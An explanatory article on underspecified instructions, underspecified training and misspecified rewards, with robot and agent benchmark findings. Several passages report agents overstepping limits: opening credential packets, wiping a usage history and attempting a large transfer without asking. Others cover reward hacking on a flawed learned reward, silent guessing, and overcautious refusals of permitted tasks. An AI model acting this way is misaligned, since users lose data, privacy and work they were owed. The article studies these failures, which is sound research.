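# Underspecified instructions, underspecified training and misspecified rewards in machine learning

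## The steps between what a person wants and what a trained system does

In machine learning, a system can do something other than what a person wanted even when its hardware and code are working. Engineers call instructions underspecified when they leave a task open, training underspecified when it could have produced many different systems, and scoring rules misspecified when they reward the wrong behaviour. All of these problems can arise in a goal-conditioned system, which is trained to pursue whichever goal it receives as input. The goal may be a target state, such as a position for a robot's arm, or a written instruction. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 model controls Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2, and a user can ask the robot to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf" (Google DeepMind, 2026).

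### Intention, instruction, interpretation, behaviour

The first step is the intention, which is what the person giving the instruction wants done, including whatever they would say if asked. Apollo's user may want this watering can and not the one beside it, and would surely object if the robot knocked over a lamp on the way, though the sentence mentions neither. The sentence is the instruction, the text or signal that conveys the goal to the system. The system then acts, and its interpretation is the reading of the instruction that best fits its behaviour.

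An interpretation in this sense describes behaviour and implies nothing about thoughts inside the machine. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires to pursue it. Behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once. A robot that lifts a red box off a top shelf could be fetching red boxes or clearing top shelves. An observer can distinguish the two goals only in a scene where they require different movements.

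Behaviour can also go wrong after a system has interpreted an instruction correctly. A robot that reaches for the right can and drops it lacks skill, and a clearer instruction would not help. Shah and colleagues show the difference between lacking skill and pursuing the wrong goal with a simulated agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which no goal explains. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept collecting penalties, which fits the goal of following the partner very well.

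Researchers write a system of this kind as a policy, π(a | s, u), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s under instruction u. For a robot, the state includes what its cameras and joint sensors register. Many papers use g, for goal, in place of u. In *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), for instance, g is a state of the environment that the agent should reach. A target state leaves little of the goal unspecified, but a sentence can leave out a good deal, so u here stands for the words the user sends, not the goal the user has in mind.

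The training reward, r(s, a, u), is the number that the developer's scoring rule assigns to action a in state s under instruction u. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a simple rule in which the agent receives 0 at every step until its distance from the goal falls below a small threshold, when it receives 1 and the episode ends. The reward has to depend on the instruction because lifting the red box should earn a point after "bring the red box" but not after "bring the blue box".

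A policy written as π(a | s, u) does not have to depend on u. If it is the same for every u, the robot ignores its instructions, but it may still do well wherever the scene alone shows what the task is. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model that saw only images, with the instruction masked, succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with the instruction.

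### What the developer settles before any instruction arrives

The developer largely settles how the system will interpret a sentence before the user types it. The most important choices are the reward, the training data and the model class, which is the set of input-output rules that a model of the chosen design can represent. These choices, the training method and the checks on the finished model make up the training pipeline.

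*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives an earlier scheme with three specifications. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, for example that a robot should move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalizes slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. In this scheme, the designer both has the goal and specifies it. In a goal-conditioned system, a developer writes the reward once and a user writes a new instruction every time. The instruction may be vague while the reward is sound, or the reverse, so a scheme for these systems needs to treat the instruction and the reward separately.

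The training distribution is the range of situations from which the developer draws examples, together with how often each situation occurs. Developers usually check a model by held-out validation, which means setting some examples aside at random, training on the rest and measuring performance on those set aside. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, liken this to a contract that covers average performance on future data from the same distribution, but not from any other. If the red box sits on the top shelf in every training example, it sits there in every held-out example as well, so the validation score is no help in distinguishing a model that fetches red boxes from one that empties top shelves.

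Inductive bias and chance partly determine which of the two the developer gets. Inductive bias is whatever makes a pipeline favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. For instance, a model of a given design may learn to use position more readily than colour. Chance enters through the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze game and then made them choose between an object of the familiar colour and one of the familiar shape. Changing only the seed could change which object an agent preferred.

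### One robot, four boxes, three causes

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot faces a rack of four shelves with one box on each, and a user tells it to "bring the red box". The robot succeeds if it delivers the box the user wants. It never drops anything, so a lack of skill can't cause it to fail.

In the four-reds case, all four boxes are red. The user wants the one with a certain customer's order in it, which is equally likely to be any of the four. Training went well, and the robot has learned to fetch a box that matches the description. Since all four match, whichever one it takes has a 1/4 chance of being the right one.

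In the top-shelf case, a robot must deliver the only red box in a warehouse, and the box lies on a random shelf. The reward was correct, giving 1 for delivering the red box and 0 for any other. However, the red box lay on the top shelf in every training scene, and the robot learned to take whatever box was there. This policy earned the maximum reward in training and in held-out validation. In the warehouse, the robot succeeds with probability 1/4, because that is how often the red box is on the top shelf.

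In the any-box case, the one red box is again on a random shelf, and this time it appeared on every shelf across the training scenes. The fault is in the reward, which gave 1 for delivering any box, whatever the instruction. The robot learned to take the box nearest its gripper, because a shorter reach earns the reward sooner. Distance is independent of colour here, so the nearest box is red with probability 1/4.

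Over 400 orders, each robot delivers about 100 right boxes and 300 wrong ones. A warehouse manager who sees only the success rate cannot tell the cases apart. The training records do not help, because all three robots earned full marks in training. The manager would learn more from the wrong boxes, which are all red in the four-reds case and never red in the other two.

A high success rate can be just as uninformative. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot policies that succeeded in 98% or more of trials on a standard set of simulated object-moving tasks. When the researchers left each scene as it was but changed the instruction to name another object in plain view, the policies went for that object in only 0.5% to 13.0% of trials and mostly headed for the old one. They had earned their near-perfect scores in scenes where the instruction named the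 familiar object.

Each of the three warehouse cases has a repair, and applying it to either of the other cases changes nothing:

| Repair | Four reds | Top shelf | Any box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the box more exactly | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Vary the red box's shelf in training | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Reward only the named box | 25% | 25% | 100% |

The figures rest on the assumption that the repaired training produces the policy the developer wanted. The 25% entries follow from the set-up. "The red box" already singles out one object in the top-shelf and any-box cases, and a longer description cannot steer a robot that goes to the top shelf or the nearest box regardless. The any-box training scenes already had the red box on every shelf, and the top-shelf reward already went only to the named box, so neither needed correcting. A developer who fixed the any-box reward but then retrained only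 on scenes with the red box on top could replace one problem with another.

Each row has a counterpart in real robots. *CLUE* (2026) considers the instruction "Pick up the apple" in a scene where several objects may fit, and argues that the robot should detect the ambiguity and ask. Asking is a way to get the more exact name from the user. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, built a system that lists the visible attributes of the candidate objects and asks about them until only one candidate remains. It prioritizes questions that people find easy to answer.

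Other robots have failed in ways similar to the top-shelf robot. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark that alters familiar test scenes, a robot closes its gripper on empty air where a bottle of salad dressing used to stand. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues used the benchmark to swap the requested object with another while leaving the instruction unchanged. Five of the six models they tested went almost exclusively to the object's old position. The sixth reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes (21%).

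More varied training can fix this, and sometimes a little variety is enough. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the variety has to break the misleading link. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a robot arm on two objects, each filmed from its own camera position, and found that the camera position overrode the instruction. The arm succeeded in 20% of trials that mixed the pairings. After the researchers added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both positions, success rose to 75%. In a simulated experiment, they increased the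 number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success fell to zero. By the same logic, a warehouse developer who used all four shelves but kept one colour on each would not have fixed the problem.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest match to the any-box case. It trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from a model that scored video of each attempt. That model gave high scores to attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came instead from the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The problem is harder to notice here than in the constructed case, because the flawed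 reward did improve the success rate, and a developer watching only that number would have thought the training had worked.

Choosing the right repair matters because a question takes a user a few seconds, while retraining takes new data and someone's labour. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that makes this choice itself. The system samples several possible plans, predicts the outcome of each, and uses a vision-language model to check which outcomes match the instruction. If more than one plan matches, the robot asks the user what they meant. If none does, it asks for human help, and the corrections become training data. With this system, a four-reds robot would ask the user. A top-shelf robot would probably find that all its plans lead to the top shelf, and would call for retraining whenever the red box was elsewhere.

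The four-reds case comes from instruction underspecification, where the instruction and its context fit several intentions that call for different behaviour. The top-shelf robot comes from pipeline underspecification, where training could have returned many models that score equally in training and validation but behave differently elsewhere. The any-box robot comes from reward misspecification, where the training score ranks some behaviour above another that better fits the developer's intention.

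## Instructions that leave the task open

"Bring the red box" leaves the task open if there are four boxes and all of them are red, but it is specific enough if three of them are blue. Whether an instruction is underspecified therefore depends on its context, meaning all the other information available to the system, such as camera images, earlier messages, files it can open and tool documentation.

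### Several intentions behind one instruction

An instruction is underspecified in a given context if it fits several intentions and no single action would satisfy all of them. Asking for a pencil from a cup of identical pencils is not underspecified, because the person doesn't care which one they get. How much underspecification matters depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. If a system is told to ship the red box and there are several, a wrong guess sends a customer somebody else's order.

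*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives a similar definition for LLM agents, which are programs that use a large language model to call tools such as email or online payment. It defines a request as underspecified when the request and the available context are together "insufficient to uniquely determine the intended action sequence". Taken literally, this is too strict, because a request to pay two bills would count as underspecified if it left the order open, even though the user will not mind which is paid first. Comparing intentions instead of action sequences avoids the problem.

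Whether an instruction leaves the task open can depend on what the user said earlier. In an example from She and colleagues, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets. They count the payment as an unjustified guess because the agent could also have rejected the request, told the user about it or asked what to do. But if the user had written an hour earlier, "Whenever a parking ticket comes in, pay it from my current account," then "handle" could only mean pay, and asking would waste the user's time.

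The case is harder when the user's standing order is in an old email that the agent could search for but has not opened. It seems best to count as context whatever the system could find with reasonable effort. Otherwise, instructions would often count as underspecified just because the agent never looked anything up, and the user would be blamed for the agent's failure to search.

Underspecification differs from linguistic ambiguity, which is a property of the words themselves. "Bank" has two meanings, but a person who asks the way to the bank to deposit a cheque has made clear which one they mean. "Send the report to the team" contains no ambiguous word, but it is underspecified if the user belongs to two teams. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives that example and another, "Book a reasonable flight". "Reasonable" is vague, meaning that it has both clear and borderline cases. The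 vagueness doesn't matter if the only fares are $200 and $2,000, but it leaves the task open if the fare is $480 and the user's limit could be $400 or $500.

Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" more narrowly, for requests that lack information anyone would need to do the task, and put requests with several valid readings in a separate class. In both cases I(u, c) has several members. An agent can always act on one of two valid readings, but it may be unable to act if it does not know which database holds the customer table.

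An instruction can also be clear and still not express what the person wants. Pu and colleagues made their test cases by deleting details from complete tasks, and they noticed that if a request for users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, the remaining "Find me all users" is a different task with nothing missing. Here I(u, c) has a single member, which is the wrong one. They discarded such cases, which made up 18 of the 233 shortened tasks they generated from one workplace benchmark. An agent has no reason to ask a question about such an instruction, so only the user can catch the mistake.

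Finally, a system may misread an instruction that is clear and correct. In another example from She and colleagues, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel $30. Their software, ProvenanceGuard, checks every tool call before it runs and blocks those it cannot trace to the request and its context. It is meant to catch calls where the agent chose the wrong tool, invented a detail or guessed at an open request. ProvenanceGuard had a lower error rate on bad calls than asking a language model whether a call looks right, at 2.1% versus 44.3% on one benchmark and 18.7% versus 32.4% on another.

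### What agents do when part of an instruction is missing

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when users leave out different parts of an instruction. It uses 48 computer tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, each with one complete instruction and six degraded versions. Each degraded version makes one kind of information either ambiguous or missing: the goal, the constraints on what the agent may do, or the context, which here means only which files, sources and tools to use.

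In the complete version of one task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal reads "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file", and the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location. The complete version of a sales-report task names the authoritative data source. The ambiguous version mentions only "available task sources", and the version with missing context omits that phrase and the instructions for submitting the report. In the complete version of a meeting-scheduling task, the agent must not open protected profiles or "validation packets", which contain credentials.

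The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with its context and carries out its tool calls. They ran each combination of task, version, model and harness three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as complete if it produced the required result by the required steps, compliant if it broke none of the task's constraints, and successful if it was both.

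| Version of the instruction | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
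| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points and left compliance above 90%. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0, and 77.5% of the runs that finished broke a rule. This result is more worrying for a user, because the finished work may look the same whether or not the agent broke a rule. One model produced identical access-log reports in all twelve of its runs under complete and ambiguous constraints, although it had opened secret material in some of those runs. Unclear context mostly led to unfinished work and long searches. Agents used about 67,000 more tokens (short pieces of text) per run than the 107,000 they used with complete instructions.

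GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates of the five models on the complete instructions and the two lowest on the degraded versions, so how well a model carried out complete instructions did not predict how well it handled instructions with gaps.

Huang and colleagues can attribute these differences to the instructions because they used a matched design. Every task appears in all seven versions, the same models and harnesses attempt each one, and the intended result stays fixed, so differences in difficulty and skill cancel out. If they had compared clear requests for some tasks with vague requests for others, the vaguely described tasks might simply have been harder. The averages also don't depend on a few unusual tasks, since each kind of degradation lowered success on at least 45 of the 48.

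But the versions differ by more than the omitted constraints. For the meeting task with missing constraints, the researchers removed the prohibition, rewrote the tool descriptions and added the sentence "Before finalization, use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." In the complete version, the packet tool's description includes a warning that it "exposes protected credentials and is not needed". In the version with missing constraints, the description is "Get the complete validation packet for this task." Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the fall in compliance from 98.7% to 4.7%.

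It is also odd to say that an agent complied with rules it never received. Huang and colleagues scored every version against the constraints in the complete one. This is a reasonable way to measure how often users get what they want, because a user who forgets to mention the credentials still wants them left alone. It is a less reasonable way to measure how well an agent follows instructions, since the agent that opened the packet did what the text suggested. The 4.7% is best read as the rate at which agents happened to respect an unstated wish.

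The completion figures have a similar problem. If an agent knows only where a file is, its best option is to ask what to do with it, but nobody answered questions in this benchmark, so a run that stopped to ask counted as incomplete. In the one pairing of model and harness that the researchers examined closely, 112 of the 141 runs with missing goals broke no rule but did not finish. The agent had asked for clarification in 55 of those 112 runs and had not asked in the other 57. The 57.2-point drop in completion therefore includes a good deal of sensible behaviour.

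### Asking, assuming and guessing

Agents can address an underspecified instruction by asking a clarifying question, but they ask least often when the gap is hardest to notice. In the AM-Bench runs, they asked in 31.8% of cases with a missing goal and 4.9% of cases with missing constraints. An agent soon runs out of things to do without a goal, but it can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing.

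Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they replaced the score with the average score of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with missing goals, and from zero to 3.2% on tasks with missing constraints. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the reply supplies everything missing and because it ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

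How often agents asked questions depended on the harness as well as the model. Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs with degraded instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A user who switches harness may find that the same model asks questions much more or less often.

Pu and colleagues tested what happens when someone does answer. They deleted details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and ran agents on the altered tasks. They called a deletion outcome-critical if the agents always failed, divergent if results varied from run to run, and benign if the agents reliably worked out the missing detail. This produced 285 tasks. The labels depend on what the tested models could work out, so a deletion that is critical for one generation of models may be benign for the next.

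On 100 of these tasks, which require an agent to choose among many online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved the complete version of each at least once in three attempts. It solved 47% when details were missing and 78% when it could ask a simulated user who knew the full task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions as Sonnet.

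An agent can take into account that its questions interrupt people. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, and in another that the user was a busy executive. It asked the first user 266 questions and the second 124. The gain in its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points with the first user and 16.7 with the second, so it kept about two-thirds of the gain while asking fewer than half as many questions.

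A simple calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Let p be the probability that the system's best guess is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong guess and k the loss from asking a question. If the answer would remove the uncertainty, the system should ask when (1 − p)L is greater than k. Suppose that fetching the wrong box wastes ten minutes of the warehouse's time and asking a question takes one minute. The four-reds robot has p = 1/4, so guessing would waste 7.5 minutes on average, and it should ask. If a note on the order made one box 95% likely, the instruction would still be underspecified, but guessing would waste only half a minute on average, so the robot should fetch that box without asking.

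Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. Pu and colleagues observed that an agent may notice when a detail is missing, but a phrase like "the file" often leads it to a confident wrong assumption. In AM-Bench, missing goals hurt performance more than ambiguous ones before answers to the agents' questions were counted. With those answers counted, the estimated success rate was 36.6% for missing goals and 31.6% for ambiguous ones, because agents asked far more often when the goal was missing.

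An agent given an incomplete instruction can ask a question, state an assumption and continue, or continue without any sign that it has noticed the gap. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted all three responses in deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They first collected conversations in which three junior researchers kept rewording their questions until they got a satisfactory answer. In 176 pairs of first and final questions, the final one contained something the first lacked. Most often this was the scope, such as a period or a population (45%), followed by the proper technical term (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

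The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks. On the largest set, with all such details removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18.1% of cases, stated an assumption in 7.6% and did not acknowledge that anything was missing in the remaining 74.3%. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked in about 1% of cases or fewer, and did not acknowledge the missing details in 87.2% and 92.8% of cases, respectively.

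Across the three benchmarks, agents given the stripped questions scored 26% to 65% lower on covering what the original question asked. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. Checking the references will therefore not reveal that a report answers a different question. When the team removed the surgical setting from a question about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

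Some omissions did not lower scores. DR Tulu scored full marks on a question about methotrexate for eczema with or without "moderate-to-severe", since its answer covered severe cases anyway. Some of the stripped questions are also arguably not underspecified. A question about inhaled tranexamic acid in general is a valid broad question, much like "Find me all users". Wen and colleagues did not filter out such cases, so part of the drop in scores comes from agents answering the question they received.

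Agents that stated an assumption did no better than those that showed no awareness of a gap, and their scores fell further in three of the four conditions. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice only the more serious gaps. If so, agents state assumptions mainly in hard cases, and stating them may not be what makes the answers worse.

### Safety by luck

An agent that guesses instead of asking can guess right, so it is difficult to judge an agent by results alone. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks, with a single change between the two tasks in each pair. The agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other, for instance because a detail is missing or two requirements conflict. It gets credit for a pair only if it responds correctly to both tasks, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

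Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most pairs right, 59.5%, of the 17 models tested, all released by spring 2026. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those where they should hold back.

The researchers also read individual runs. In one, the user asked the agent to "finalize" something, which could have meant saving it or sending it, and Claude Opus 4.7 saved it. In another, "reconcile" could have meant reporting a discrepancy or placing orders to correct it, and GPT-4o only reported it. Neither model pointed out the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues call this "safety-by-luck", which is a fair name because Opus 4.7 did not always choose the safer action. When asked to "clear each one up" for several items, it wiped a usage history without first finding out what the user meant by "clear".

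Luck outside the model can also prevent harm. Three models tried to carry out an instruction to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal account, and failed only because the account held $4,825.33. The instruction was clear, but the models should have hesitated because the user had likely made a mistake.

Telling agents to be more careful helps some of them and harms others. Liu and colleagues added a paragraph to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that required the agent to refuse or ask whenever a request was unclear, inconsistent or impossible with its tools. Gemini 3 Flash had been too ready to act, and its score rose from 40.1% to 62.9% of pairs. Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and its score fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it began to hold back on tasks it should have carried out.

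### Complete instructions and competent readers

Writing instructions without gaps may be impossible, as economists and legal scholars have long argued it is for contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) takes up their idea of a complete contingent contract, which would specify what each party owes for every action in every possible state of the world. People cannot foresee every circumstance or describe all of those they do foresee without ambiguity, and writing everything down would cost too much. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps even though it looks complete, because neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

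Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory of incomplete contracts to the rewards that developers write, and conclude that misspecified rewards are largely unavoidable. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) applies the theory to written instructions. It treats a client's request to an AI financial adviser as an informal contract that can never cover every situation the adviser will meet.

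An instruction can omit some contingencies without being underspecified. No instruction covers every contingency, so if every omission left the task open, every instruction would be underspecified and the word would be useless. "Bring the red box" would be underspecified even if there were only one red box on the rack, because the user has not said what to do if the fire alarm goes off.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is false. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress, most of the gaps in human agreements are filled by terms that culture and law imply, including legal standards such as "reasonable". A pea farmer knows that rotten peas don't count, even if the contract doesn't say so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI researchers work on systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

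This suggests that an instruction is deficient only if a competent reader could not fill the gap. A competent reader here is someone who knows the language and the ordinary norms of the work, has the same context as the system, and has to decide without asking. The four-reds instruction is deficient by this test, because even an experienced warehouse worker could not tell which red box holds the order. The question about tranexamic acid is also deficient if the person wanted to know about tonsillectomies, since a pharmacologist could not have guessed that. The question about methotrexate is not deficient. "Finalize" is deficient if nothing in the context shows whether the user wants the document sent.

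The test is most useful for constraints that people leave unstated because they are obvious. Any competent reader of the watering-can instruction would avoid breaking the lamp, so the instruction is sound, and the lack of any mention of lamps does not excuse a robot that smashes one.

The rule about credentials in AM-Bench is a harder case. It also might seem too obvious to state, since an assistant arranging a meeting shouldn't open a file of passwords, but the assistant would have to know that the file contained passwords. In the version with missing constraints, the tool's description doesn't indicate this, and the instruction recommends any validation material that looks useful. A conscientious human assistant would probably have opened the file too. By this test the instruction is deficient, and it is worse than one that left the subject out, because it would mislead a competent reader.

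A fairer experiment would delete the prohibition, keep the warning that the packet exposes credentials and is not needed, and add no invitation to open it. A competent reader would still leave the packet alone, and an agent that opened it would have failed to infer a constraint that people infer without thinking. AM-Bench has no such version, so its 4.7% does not measure how well agents respect obvious but unstated constraints.

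One weakness of the test is that norms differ between workplaces. In some offices an assistant opens all of the manager's mail, and in others this would be grounds for dismissal. Even a competent newcomer told to "deal with the post" cannot tell which kind of office this is, so the instruction is open for them but not for someone who has worked there for a year.

Leaving a gap can also be sensible. Economists have studied contracts that parties deliberately leave incomplete because they expect to renegotiate once they know more, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list this as one reason contracts are incomplete. A user who writes a short instruction and expects questions is doing much the same thing. This works with an assistant that asks, but works poorly with agents that ask about missing constraints in one run out of twenty.

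## Training pipelines that many different models satisfy

The top-shelf robot was given a clear instruction but failed because its training rewarded taking the top box as much as looking for red. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with similar scores on held-out data from the training distribution.

### Models that score equally well

The definition starts from the model class, F. Each predictor f in F takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a guess f(x) at the correct label y. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the guess is, and the risk of f is its average loss over the training distribution P:

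R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

F* is the set of predictors in F whose risk is close to the lowest achievable. Held-out validation estimates risk, so it can show that a predictor lies outside F*, but it cannot rank the predictors inside. A pipeline that uses only risk therefore returns an arbitrary member of F*.

A large F* is often harmless. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the network's list of weights but none of its outputs. A large F* becomes a problem when its models behave differently on inputs that matter after deployment.

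"Close to the lowest" also needs a tolerance. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines one for a related concept, the Rashomon set, which contains every model in the class whose error is within ε of a reference model's. If the reference model errs on 4% of cases, a model that errs on 4.8% belongs to the set when ε is 0.01 but not when it is 0.005. The right ε depends on the application. The Rashomon set also includes models that score well but that the training method would never find. D'Amour and colleagues refer only to predictors the pipeline could return, and this difference matters a good deal for agents that learn goals.

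### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard epidemic model. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The disease spreads at a rate β, and an infected person stays infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

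At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D a day. Early case counts can be used to estimate that difference, but not β or D separately.

Suppose the infection counts grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, doubling about once a week. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 5 fits these counts, because 0.3 − 1/5 = 0.1. So does one with β = 0.15 and D = 20, because 0.15 − 1/20 = 0.1. In a city of a million people with ten initial infections, about 200 people would be infected on day 30 in either case.

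The forecasts separate once a noticeable share of the city has caught the disease. Infections peak when dI/dt = 0, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). The product βD is the basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Dividing the equation for I by the matching one for S, dS/dt = −β(S/N)I, and integrating gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

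peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀.

| | Short illness | Long illness |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| D | 5 days | 20 days |
| Early growth, β − 1/D | 0.1 a day | 0.1 a day |
| R₀ = βD | 1.5 | 3 |
| Infected at the peak | 6.3% | 30.0% |

The city cannot tell from a month of case counts whether to expect 63,000 or 300,000 people to be ill at once. Setting some of those days aside for validation would not help, because both forecasts match them too. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, which improves a starting guess in small steps, the result depended on the starting value of D. Two of their fits matched the early data equally well but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

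Underspecification differs from model misspecification, in which no member of the model class matches the process that produced the data. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the epidemic model itself, so the fitting procedure could have chosen the true β and D. If people could catch the disease twice, the model would be misspecified, and a statistician could add a term for lost immunity. Here, an extra term would only create more ways to fit the same early counts. Information from outside the counts is more useful. For example, if doctors find that patients stay infectious for about five days, then D = 5, and the growth rate gives β = 0.3.

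### Changing only the seed

Nobody can work out F* by algebra for a neural network with millions of parameters, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it by retraining a model many times, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the random seed. They checked that the held-out scores agreed, then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to show differences that do not appear on ordinary held-out data. A stress test may compare subgroups, alter a whole dataset (by blurring every photograph, for instance) or change one thing about an input to see whether the output changes as it should. Jiang and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they gave robots a new instruction in a familiar scene.

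In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. On held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. As a stress test, they used ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation and simulated snow to the same photographs. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on clean photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

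The spread depended on the corruption. It was only 0.3 points for altered brightness, and even the 2.4-point spread for pixelation was small compared with the average fall of 56 points. The seed can explain the differences between copies, but not why they all performed badly.

Underspecification also occurs in linear models. The same team built 1,000 linear scores that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for its neighbours, and each score used a different set of stand-ins. All the scores did about equally well on British participants in UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their errors varied far more on participants classed as non-British, and performance on the two groups was only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.135). The usual method of choosing stand-ins did slightly better than the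 rest on the British group and no better on the non-British group.

The team also trained the language model BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. They differed much more in how closely their associations between gender and occupation matched US employment statistics, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7.

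Newer experiments on language models have found sharper splits. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds for each setting. One possible rule is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, but the correct rule in English is to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the first-auxiliary rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

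Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The researchers tested the models on sentences that separate the rules, where the correct rule scores 100% and the other 0%. On one mixture of training data, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so an average over the seeds would describe hardly any of them. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently.

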